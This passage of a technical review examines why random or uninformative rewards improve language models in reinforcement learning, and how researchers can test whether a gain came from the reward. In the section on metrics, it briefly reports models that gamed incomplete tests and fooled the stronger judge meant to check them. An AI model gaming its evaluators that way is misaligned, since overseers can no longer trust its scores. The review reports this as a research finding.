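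These results make a bias in GRPO plausible, but a bias that raises accuracy in some runs and lowers it in others doesn't explain a consistent gain of 20 points well. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. They trained the same model with settings copied from Shao and colleagues and got nearly the opposite result. Runs with clipping sometimes lost accuracy, and runs without it often gained. They also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's answers. With random rewards and no clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply.

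So clipping isn't necessary for a gain. Both groups found that training without it was unstable, and part of their disagreement may be due to chance differences between their runs.

Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too rare to matter. It affected about 0.1% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and never more than 0.2%, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. This calculation is weaker evidence against clipping than the experiments, because the two parts accumulate differently. Under random rewards the unclipped part is noise, which partly cancels, so over $n$ independent updates it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while a steady bias from clipping grows in proportion to $n$. At a ratio of exactly 17, the bias would catch up after about 290 updates ($17^2 = 289$), which is within the length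 of these training runs.

They did find that clipping affects entropy. With clipping, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily under random rewards, and without clipping it rose. Their theory of the unclipped case partly explains the rise. For a choice between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the expected drop in entropy from one small update is proportional to

$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

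At $p = 0.6$ this is 0.92, so entropy falls. At $p = 0.9$ it is −0.76, so entropy rises. The sign changes at about $p = 0.82$. Random updates therefore sharpen a fairly even distribution and flatten a very peaked one, at least under the idealized update analysed, which divides each change by the option's probability, as natural policy gradient does.

Accuracy could improve whether entropy fell or rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharpening produces the gain. When Chen and colleagues replaced the training problems with harder ones from past papers of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs without improving much. They conclude that concentrating probability on the model's most likely answers helps only when those answers are mostly right.

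### Memorized test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that the useful habit random rewards strengthen may be recall of memorized solutions. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the study found substantial contamination, meaning that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data apparently included MATH-500 problems. Training could then improve the score by making the model recall solutions from that data. This explanation is compatible with clipping bias, which concerns how the update favours a habit, because contamination concerns which habit is favoured.

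Some of Shao and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The two contests have the same format, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain all of the change in results between them, although the AIME results were noisy.

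Other results are harder to explain by simple recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it had learned more than the final answers. But it stopped writing code when they reworded the same problems around a different story. It had probably learned a procedure that depended on recognizing the wording, which is more than remembering an answer but less than being able to solve the problem.

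*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the network and describes particular layers as switching the model from reasoning to recall. Its tests treat any question that the model answered incorrectly before training and correctly after it as leaked. This assumes much of what the study tries to show, because questions the model had learned to solve would also be counted as leaked.

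Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the cause of the gains. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved little even though it may also have been trained on the test problems, which suggests that contamination alone isn't enough to produce the gains. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did improve, but they also report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in its base and teacher models, so its improvement doesn't rule out contamination.

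### Whether stronger models benefit more

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. Suppose a model gives $G$ answers to a problem and $n$ of them are correct. With accurate rewards, the correct answers would together receive a centred reward of $n(1-n/G)$. With coin flips they receive zero on average. The expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and 0.94 when 15 are correct. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which fits their observation that training curves were smoother for models that already scored around 70% than for those around 50%.

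However, the formula doesn't explain why random rewards would improve a model. It is symmetrical, so a model with 4 correct answers loses exactly as much as one with 12. More importantly, the loss is the benefit that accurate rewards would have brought. Random rewards don't favor correct answers on average, whatever the model's ability. Something else has to turn random updates into progress, and Chen and colleagues' experiments are evidence against both clipping and falling entropy as a general explanation.

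The observation behind the formula may still be right. Shao and colleagues also found that smaller models benefited less, and suggested that larger ones have more useful knowledge that training can bring out. But the models in these comparisons differ in pretraining data and habits as well as strength, so nobody has isolated strength as the cause.

### Rewarding the model's own likelihood

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested sharpening more directly by making it the goal of training. Their objective has the standard form

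$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $D$ penalizes its distance from a reference distribution. In one set of runs, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In another, the reward was $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. This second reward contains no information about correctness and directly favours whatever the original model already finds likely. Both versions dropped the penalty and used REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline on fresh samples, which avoids any argument over clipping.

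The table gives MATH-500 accuracy for two models with about 3 billion parameters. Power sampling sharpens a model's distribution without training by drawing whole answers in proportion to their original probability raised to a power, here the fourth.

| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 38.2 |
| Beam search, no training | 69.2 | 44.8 |
| Power sampling, no training | 65.8 | 46.3 |
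| Trained on own likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 |
| Trained on own likelihood, last checkpoint | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| Trained on correct answers, best checkpoint | 66.8 | 51.5 |
| Trained on correct answers, last checkpoint | 66.9 | 51.5 |

Sharpening could clearly help. For Qwen, beam search on the original model beat training on correct answers, although the trained model's answers were sampled randomly at a temperature of 1. For Llama, training with the task reward scored at least five points higher than every form of sharpening.

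Training with likelihood as the reward always collapsed if it went on long enough, because short outputs are more likely. Google's engineers had corrected for the same bias in beam search. A 200-token solution with an average log-probability of −0.05 per token has a total of −10. A five-token reply with an average of −1.2 has a total of −6, so it earns a higher reward even though the model is far less sure of each token. As training went on, answers got shorter and accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so the fault was in the objective rather than the optimizer.

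Mittal and colleagues checked this by computing the reward over a fixed number of tokens, including those after the end of the answer, so that stopping early no longer increased it. The last Qwen checkpoint then scored 60.0% instead of 19.6%, and the last Llama checkpoint 44.5% instead of 1.9%. The bias towards short outputs also explains why a little sharpening can be better than a lot. Beam search examines only a few candidates, so it never finds the very short outputs that an exhaustive search would select.

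Sharpening without training stopped helping on harder problems. The next table shows the results of a newer and stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on three contests. HMMT is a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 | 27.6 | 9.4 |
| Beam search, no training | 30.0 | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| Trained on own likelihood, best checkpoint | 35.4 | 28.5 | 13.6 |
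| Trained on own likelihood, last checkpoint | 12.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Trained on correct answers, best checkpoint | 43.4 | 29.0 | 16.6 |
| Trained on correct answers, last checkpoint | 40.9 | 32.2 | 16.6 |

Rewarding correct answers led to higher scores on all three contests, though by only half a point on the AIME of 2025 when comparing the best checkpoints. The best likelihood-trained checkpoint still gained 5.9 points on the AIME of 2024, over 40% of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Choosing that checkpoint presumably required scoring the model on problems with known answers, so the choice used some information about correctness, just as the choice in the 2019 translation experiment used information about BLEU.

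The share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts helps distinguish sharpening from learning. On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-3B on correct answers hardly changed this share (87.5% before, 87.9% after), although accuracy on a single attempt rose by almost nine points. The model mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. On AIME 2024, the same kind of training raised Qwen3-4B's share from 45.6% to 66.7%. Making the original model's most likely answers more frequent would not be expected to produce that increase.

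Mittal and colleagues also combined the two goals by adding the task reward to training that pulled Qwen2.5-3B towards a heavily sharpened version of itself. The last checkpoint scored 19.8% on MATH-500 with no task reward, 19.4% with a weak one, and 65.6% when that weak reward was made a hundred times stronger. An informative reward could therefore prevent the collapse, but only if it outweighed the pull towards short answers.

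They didn't train on random rewards, so their results don't identify what happened in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They do show that sharpening and rewarding correct answers lead to different models, even when the models get similar scores on an easy test.

### How far the parallel with translation goes

The mathematics and translation results are most alike in which models benefit. The OLMo2 models, which gained substantially only from correct rewards, behaved like Kiegeland and Kreutzer's translation model on unfamiliar text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is closer to Choshen and colleagues' model, which was trained on familiar text and gained about as much from a constant reward as from BLEU. When a model has already learned the needed behaviour in pretraining, reinforcement learning has more to bring out by accident.

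The uninformative rewards must have produced the 2019 and 2025 gains in different ways, though. Clipping bias can't explain the 2019 gain, because Choshen and colleagues' algorithm didn't use the kind of clipping that GRPO does. Since GRPO centres its rewards, the 2025 gain can't have come from raising the probability of every sample.

The evidence that falling entropy causes the gains is weak in both translation and mathematics, although the two fields seem to have it in common. In translation, the constant reward produced the most peaked models in 2021 but did not improve BLEU. In mathematics, accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose, and the likelihood-trained models lost both entropy and accuracy.

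Random rewards could bring 20 points in mathematics, while a constant reward brought less than half a point in translation, probably because the tasks differ. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and one early choice, such as starting to write Python, can decide which. The same choice comes up in almost every problem, so a small shift in how often the model makes it can change hundreds of answers. A translation's BLEU score depends on many separate word choices, most of which matter only in their own sentence. The nearest equivalent in translation is a choice that affects the whole output, such as which Chinese script to use.

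Contamination also differs between the two cases. Before reinforcement learning, the 2019 translation model had already seen its training references, but its test sentences were separate. Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the test problems, so a gain on MATH-500 could look like better reasoning when the model has only become more likely to recall a solution.

The two debates have had little direct contact. Shao and colleagues cite the 2019 translation paper once, in a list of works suggesting that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, and don't discuss its constant-reward run. Mittal and colleagues cite two translation papers on beam search and length, but not the dispute over rewards. However, for their leave-one-out baseline, they cite a 2024 paper that Kreutzer co-wrote on bringing REINFORCE back for training language models.

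## How to test whether a gain came from the reward

To attribute a gain to the reward, researchers need to know what the same training would have done if the reward had carried no information about quality. They can't observe this, because removing the information also changes the size of the updates and what the model samples next. They can only approximate it with controls, each of which keeps different parts of the original training unchanged.

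### Taking the information out of the reward

The simplest control is a constant reward. Under plain REINFORCE, training still tries to raise the probability of every sampled output, but the reward no longer favors some outputs over others. Under GRPO, minimum risk training or an average baseline, a constant reward soon produces no updates, so it can't serve as a control. If BLEU rewards average 0.3, a constant of 0.3 would be a closer match than a constant of 1, which would make the updates more than three times as large on average unless the optimizer rescales them.

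A random reward can be used with all of these algorithms, and the easiest way to give it the right distribution of values is to compute the real rewards and shuffle them. In the earlier group of four translations, with rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, shuffling gives the 0.6 to a translation chosen by chance, but the four advantages are still −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The updates are about as large as in the real run and on average favour no translation over another. Rewards set by coin flips would give advantages of different sizes.

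One random-reward run is weak evidence, because whether it improves or worsens the model is partly luck. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports eight random-reward runs from each of twelve checkpoints of a language model. At one checkpoint, six of the eight runs improved the model and two made it worse. At two others, all eight made it worse. Oertell and colleagues found that the result also depends on the algorithm.

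The reward run may beat the random run only because the random rewards did damage. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in a different kind of experiment. Some copies of a model got rewards that depended on their own actions, and paired copies got rewards that didn't. The copies with control over their rewards later gained 3.24 points more on new targets. To test whether control had helped or its absence had harmed, the study added reference copies that did the rest of the training without learning from rewards. The copies with control beat the reference copies by 3.81 points, and those without control beat them by 0.56 (interval −0.22 to 1.50), so there was no sign of net harm. The equivalent for translation is to compare both runs with the pretrained model and, if the procedure includes a supervised loss, with a run trained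 on that loss alone.

Researchers can also weaken the reward in steps. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describe the remaining signal for rewards of 0 or 1 as

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

where $\rho^{+}$ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and $\rho^{-}$ is the share of right answers that don't. A perfect reward has $J = 1$ and a coin flip has $J = 0$. In one experiment they summarize, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions left $J$ at 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. A fifth of the signal was enough for about 95% of the gain. At 50% flips, where $J = 0$, the model didn't learn. So a gain that survives a very noisy reward is no evidence that the reward was irrelevant. The control has to remove the signal completely.

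Self-training on the model's own outputs tests whether new source sentences and further updates are enough to produce the gain. It adds little to a constant-reward control if the outputs are random samples, and outputs from beam search carry some information of their own.

### Better decoding for the pretrained model

Tuning the pretrained model's temperature and beam size shows whether users could have had the gain without further training. On familiar text, Kiegeland and Kreutzer's policy gradient raised the score with greedy decoding by 0.35 points, but switching the pretrained model from greedy decoding to a beam of five raised its score by 0.63. On unfamiliar text, the pretrained model scored at most 20.35 with any of three beam sizes, while the model trained with policy gradient scored 22.34 with greedy decoding.

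The tuned model needs the same search over settings as the pretrained model, or the comparison favours the pretrained one. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that changing the temperature moved some models' accuracy on mathematics by up to 15 percentage points, and they recommended choosing it separately for each model. Mittal and colleagues compared beam search with training but didn't give the trained model a beam search, so their comparison favoured the pretrained model.

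If a decoding method matches the gain from training, that doesn't prove that training worked by sharpening, since the two can correct the same mistakes in different ways. Training may also be worthwhile if it makes a fast decoding method as good as a slow one. Mittal and colleagues found that beam search took only slightly longer than ordinary sampling, but power sampling took much longer.

### Other rewards, other metrics and human raters

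Training with a different informative reward tests whether the model follows the reward it gets. This test can't show what caused a gain that appears with both rewards, as Feng and colleagues' comparison of BLEU and COMET-Kiwi rewards showed.

Testing with a metric that the reward didn't use guards against a different error, mistaking a higher score for better output. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which incomplete program tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20. But a second metric may share the reward metric's faults. In another experiment they cite, models trained against one judge also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

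A rise on an independent metric doesn't show that the reward caused it. BLEU was independent of the reward in the 2019 constant-reward run, and it still rose by 0.41.

Human judgment has the same limit if raters only compare the tuned model with the pretrained one, as they did at Google in 2016, because that comparison tests the whole procedure. To test the reward, raters would have to compare translations from the reward run with those from the control run. The difference is likely to be small, so raters would need to judge many pairs. If they truly prefer one system in 55% of the pairs where they have a preference, a study needs about 780 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level. Fifty pairs are enough only if the preference is about 70% or higher.

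### A second model and a second domain

All these controls can give a correct result for one model that is misleading when generalized to others. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and Qwen2.5-Math is the model with the largest known response to random rewards. *Mirage or Method?*, presented at ICLR in 2026, links several surprising claims about reinforcement learning to how well a model already fits the task.

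The range of training prompts may also matter. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that random rewards help when the prompts are narrow and the model usually answers them correctly, because training then reinforces mostly correct answers. With broad prompts, the same rewards would reinforce arbitrary behaviour and make the model forget. If this hypothesis is correct, a random-reward control on a narrow set of mathematics problems can't replace one on mixed tasks.

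Testing a reward in a second domain can give misleading results if the first experiment's settings don't suit that domain. The reward may look useless there because the learning rate is wrong or the pretrained model is too weak to sample translations worth rewarding.

### The share of a gain due to the reward

Once there is a control, the obvious calculation is

$$\text{share} = \frac{G_{\text{reward}} - G_{\text{control}}}{G_{\text{reward}}}$$

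where each $G$ is a gain over the pretrained model.

| Experiment | Gain with reward | Gain with control | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, German–English | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 2021, in-domain, greedy decoding | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 89% |
| 2021, cross-domain, beam of five | 2.27 | 0.09 | 2.18 | 96% |
| 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random reward | 29.1 | 21.4 | 7.7 | 26% |

The translation rows use constant rewards, and the cross-domain control ran at a tenth of the usual learning rate, where it did best.

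The percentages are less precise than they look. An error of 0.1 BLEU in the control's gain would change the cross-domain share by 4 percentage points and the 2019 share by 24. If repeated runs in the 2019 experiment had a standard deviation of 0.1 BLEU, the 2019 share would have a standard deviation of about 33 points, and a true share of 50% would be compatible with the result. The share can also exceed 100%, in which case it can't be read as a fraction of the gain. In Song and colleagues' document experiments, Content-BLEU rose by 1.2 with its own reward and fell by 0.8 with the nearly constant XML-Validity reward, which gives a share of 167%.

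More fundamentally, the formula treats the gain as a sum of two separate parts. Suppose random updates would correct 40 errors in a test set, and an informative reward would correct the same 40 and two more. The formula attributes about 5% of the gain to the reward's information, even if that information would have corrected all 42 errors without the random effect.

The parts of the reward can also work against each other. In the cross-domain runs of 2021, the informative part gained 4.18 points by itself, and the constant part at most 0.09. If these gains added up, the two together would gain a little over 4 points, but plain policy gradient, which uses both, gained 2.27. The sum would work only if the constant reward had made the model about 1.9 points worse at the usual learning rate, and the reported score may not show such a loss. It is therefore safer to report the difference between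 the two runs, with its uncertainty, than the share.

### Learning rates and checkpoints

Whether the control should use the reward run's learning rate or its own best rate depends on the question being tested. Using the same settings tests what the reward's information added to that particular run. Tuning the control separately tests whether any uninformative run could have done as well, which is a stricter test of whether the reward mattered. In the 2021 cross-domain experiment, the control's gain was zero at the shared rate and 0.09 at the lower one, so the choice hardly mattered. It could decide the result in other experiments, because a rate that suits informative rewards may badly damage a model trained on noise.

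Tuning can itself produce gains, so the control should get as many tuning attempts as the reward run. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does this in its test of VEPO, a variant of GRPO whose updates also depend on the probability the model assigns to each answer. The control removes that dependence but keeps the rest of the update and the same tuning budget. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with three random seeds, and beat the control by 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4. The dependence on probability therefore accounted for about 60% of the gain. Each comparison used the same seed for both methods, so the differences varied much less than the separate scores, which had standard deviations of around half a point.

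Selecting the best checkpoint can hide a failed control. Mittal and colleagues' Qwen model started at 58.3% on MATH-500. At the best checkpoints, training on correct answers gained 8.5 points and training on the model's own likelihood gained 5.2, so the share of the gain that the control did not reproduce is 39%. At the last checkpoints, the gains were 8.6 and −38.7, and the share is 550%. The first figure reflects how much the control can improve the model if training stops in time, and the second reflects where the control leads if training continues. Selecting the best checkpoint probably also hides what training did in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant-reward runs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the final and the best checkpoint.

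Selecting the checkpoint with the best development score also favours whichever run had more checkpoints to choose from, because scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation of this variation is 0.2 BLEU, the best of thirty independent checkpoints will score about 0.4 BLEU above the average. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

### How many runs are enough

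For two training methods whose scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs, the number of runs needed per method to detect a true difference $\Delta$ is approximately

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The run counts here assume 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that it takes about a hundred runs to detect a 2-point difference and 16 to detect a 5-point difference, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. Results vary less between runs in other set-ups. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's standard deviations over five runs were between 1.1 and 2.3 points. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about eight runs would be enough to detect a 2-point difference.

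In translation, with a standard deviation of 0.1 BLEU, detecting a difference of 0.1 BLEU takes 16 runs per method. Confirming that a BLEU reward beats a constant one by 0.01 would take about 1,600 runs per method, so nobody is likely to settle the 2019 comparison that precisely. A more sensible aim is to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

A small number of runs can make a chance difference look real or leave a real one statistically insignificant. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), a variant of GRPO beat the ordinary method by 1.0 points on single attempts in the main run, then trailed it by 0.1 and 0.5 in two further runs. Its advantage with 256 attempts held up in all three. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, correct rewards beat random ones by as much as 98.5 points, but with only two correct-reward runs per checkpoint, the study's test gave a p-value of 0.5.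 A difference that large is plainly not chance, but a test that counts only the direction of each change needs at least six runs that all agree to get below 0.05.

Repeating the evaluation takes less compute than repeating the training, and the two are easy to confuse. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the same models 20 times with different random seeds, and scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 percentage points. The test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten evaluations on tests this small. Repeated evaluation gives a better estimate of one trained model's accuracy, but it doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out.

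### Weak starting scores

Sometimes a reported gain disappears when the models are re-evaluated, so there is no gain to explain. The original paper on OpenRS, a family of small models trained with reinforcement learning, reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the models and found no significant improvement. On AIME 2024, for example, one of the models scored 28.9% and its starting model 28.7%. They did confirm other gains. Oat-Zero, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although on AIME 2025 it scored 8.8% and its starting model 8.7%.

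Shao and colleagues started the same Qwen model at 49.4% in their random-reward experiment. If the starting score should have been 64.3% and their trained models' scores stand, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 to 14.2 points and the gain from random rewards from 21.4 to 6.5. The share of the correct-reward gain that is due to correctness then rises from 26% to 54%.

But a better evaluation might also change the trained models' scores. Chandak and colleagues also posted their critique on the forum LessWrong, as *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), and a commenter objected that a better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, which would leave both gains unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally re-evaluate all the models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained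 models had not been released. The commenter concluded that the criticized papers offered too little evidence for their claims. This is a weaker criticism than saying the papers were wrong, and a fairer one given the evidence available.

### What each result permits

The conclusions in this table assume a fair starting score, equal tuning and enough runs to measure the difference that matters.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
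|---|---|
| The reward run improves, but constant-reward and random-reward runs don't | This model needed the information in the reward to make this gain |
| A control gains about as much as the reward run | A gain of this size doesn't require the information, though the reward run may still have used it |
| A control gains clearly less, but more than nothing | The information added roughly the difference between the runs, and the procedure can help without it |
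| A control makes the model worse | The informative reward prevented damage. Only a comparison with the pretrained model shows whether it also brought an improvement |
| Better decoding gives the pretrained model the same score | Users can get the gain without training, and its cause in the trained model remains open |
| Two rewards each improve mainly their own metric | The rewards steered the model, but any gain they share still needs a random-reward control |
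| The rewarded metric rises, but other metrics and human ratings don't | The training raised the metric, and there is no evidence of better output |
| The pattern appears in only one model or domain | The conclusion applies to that combination |
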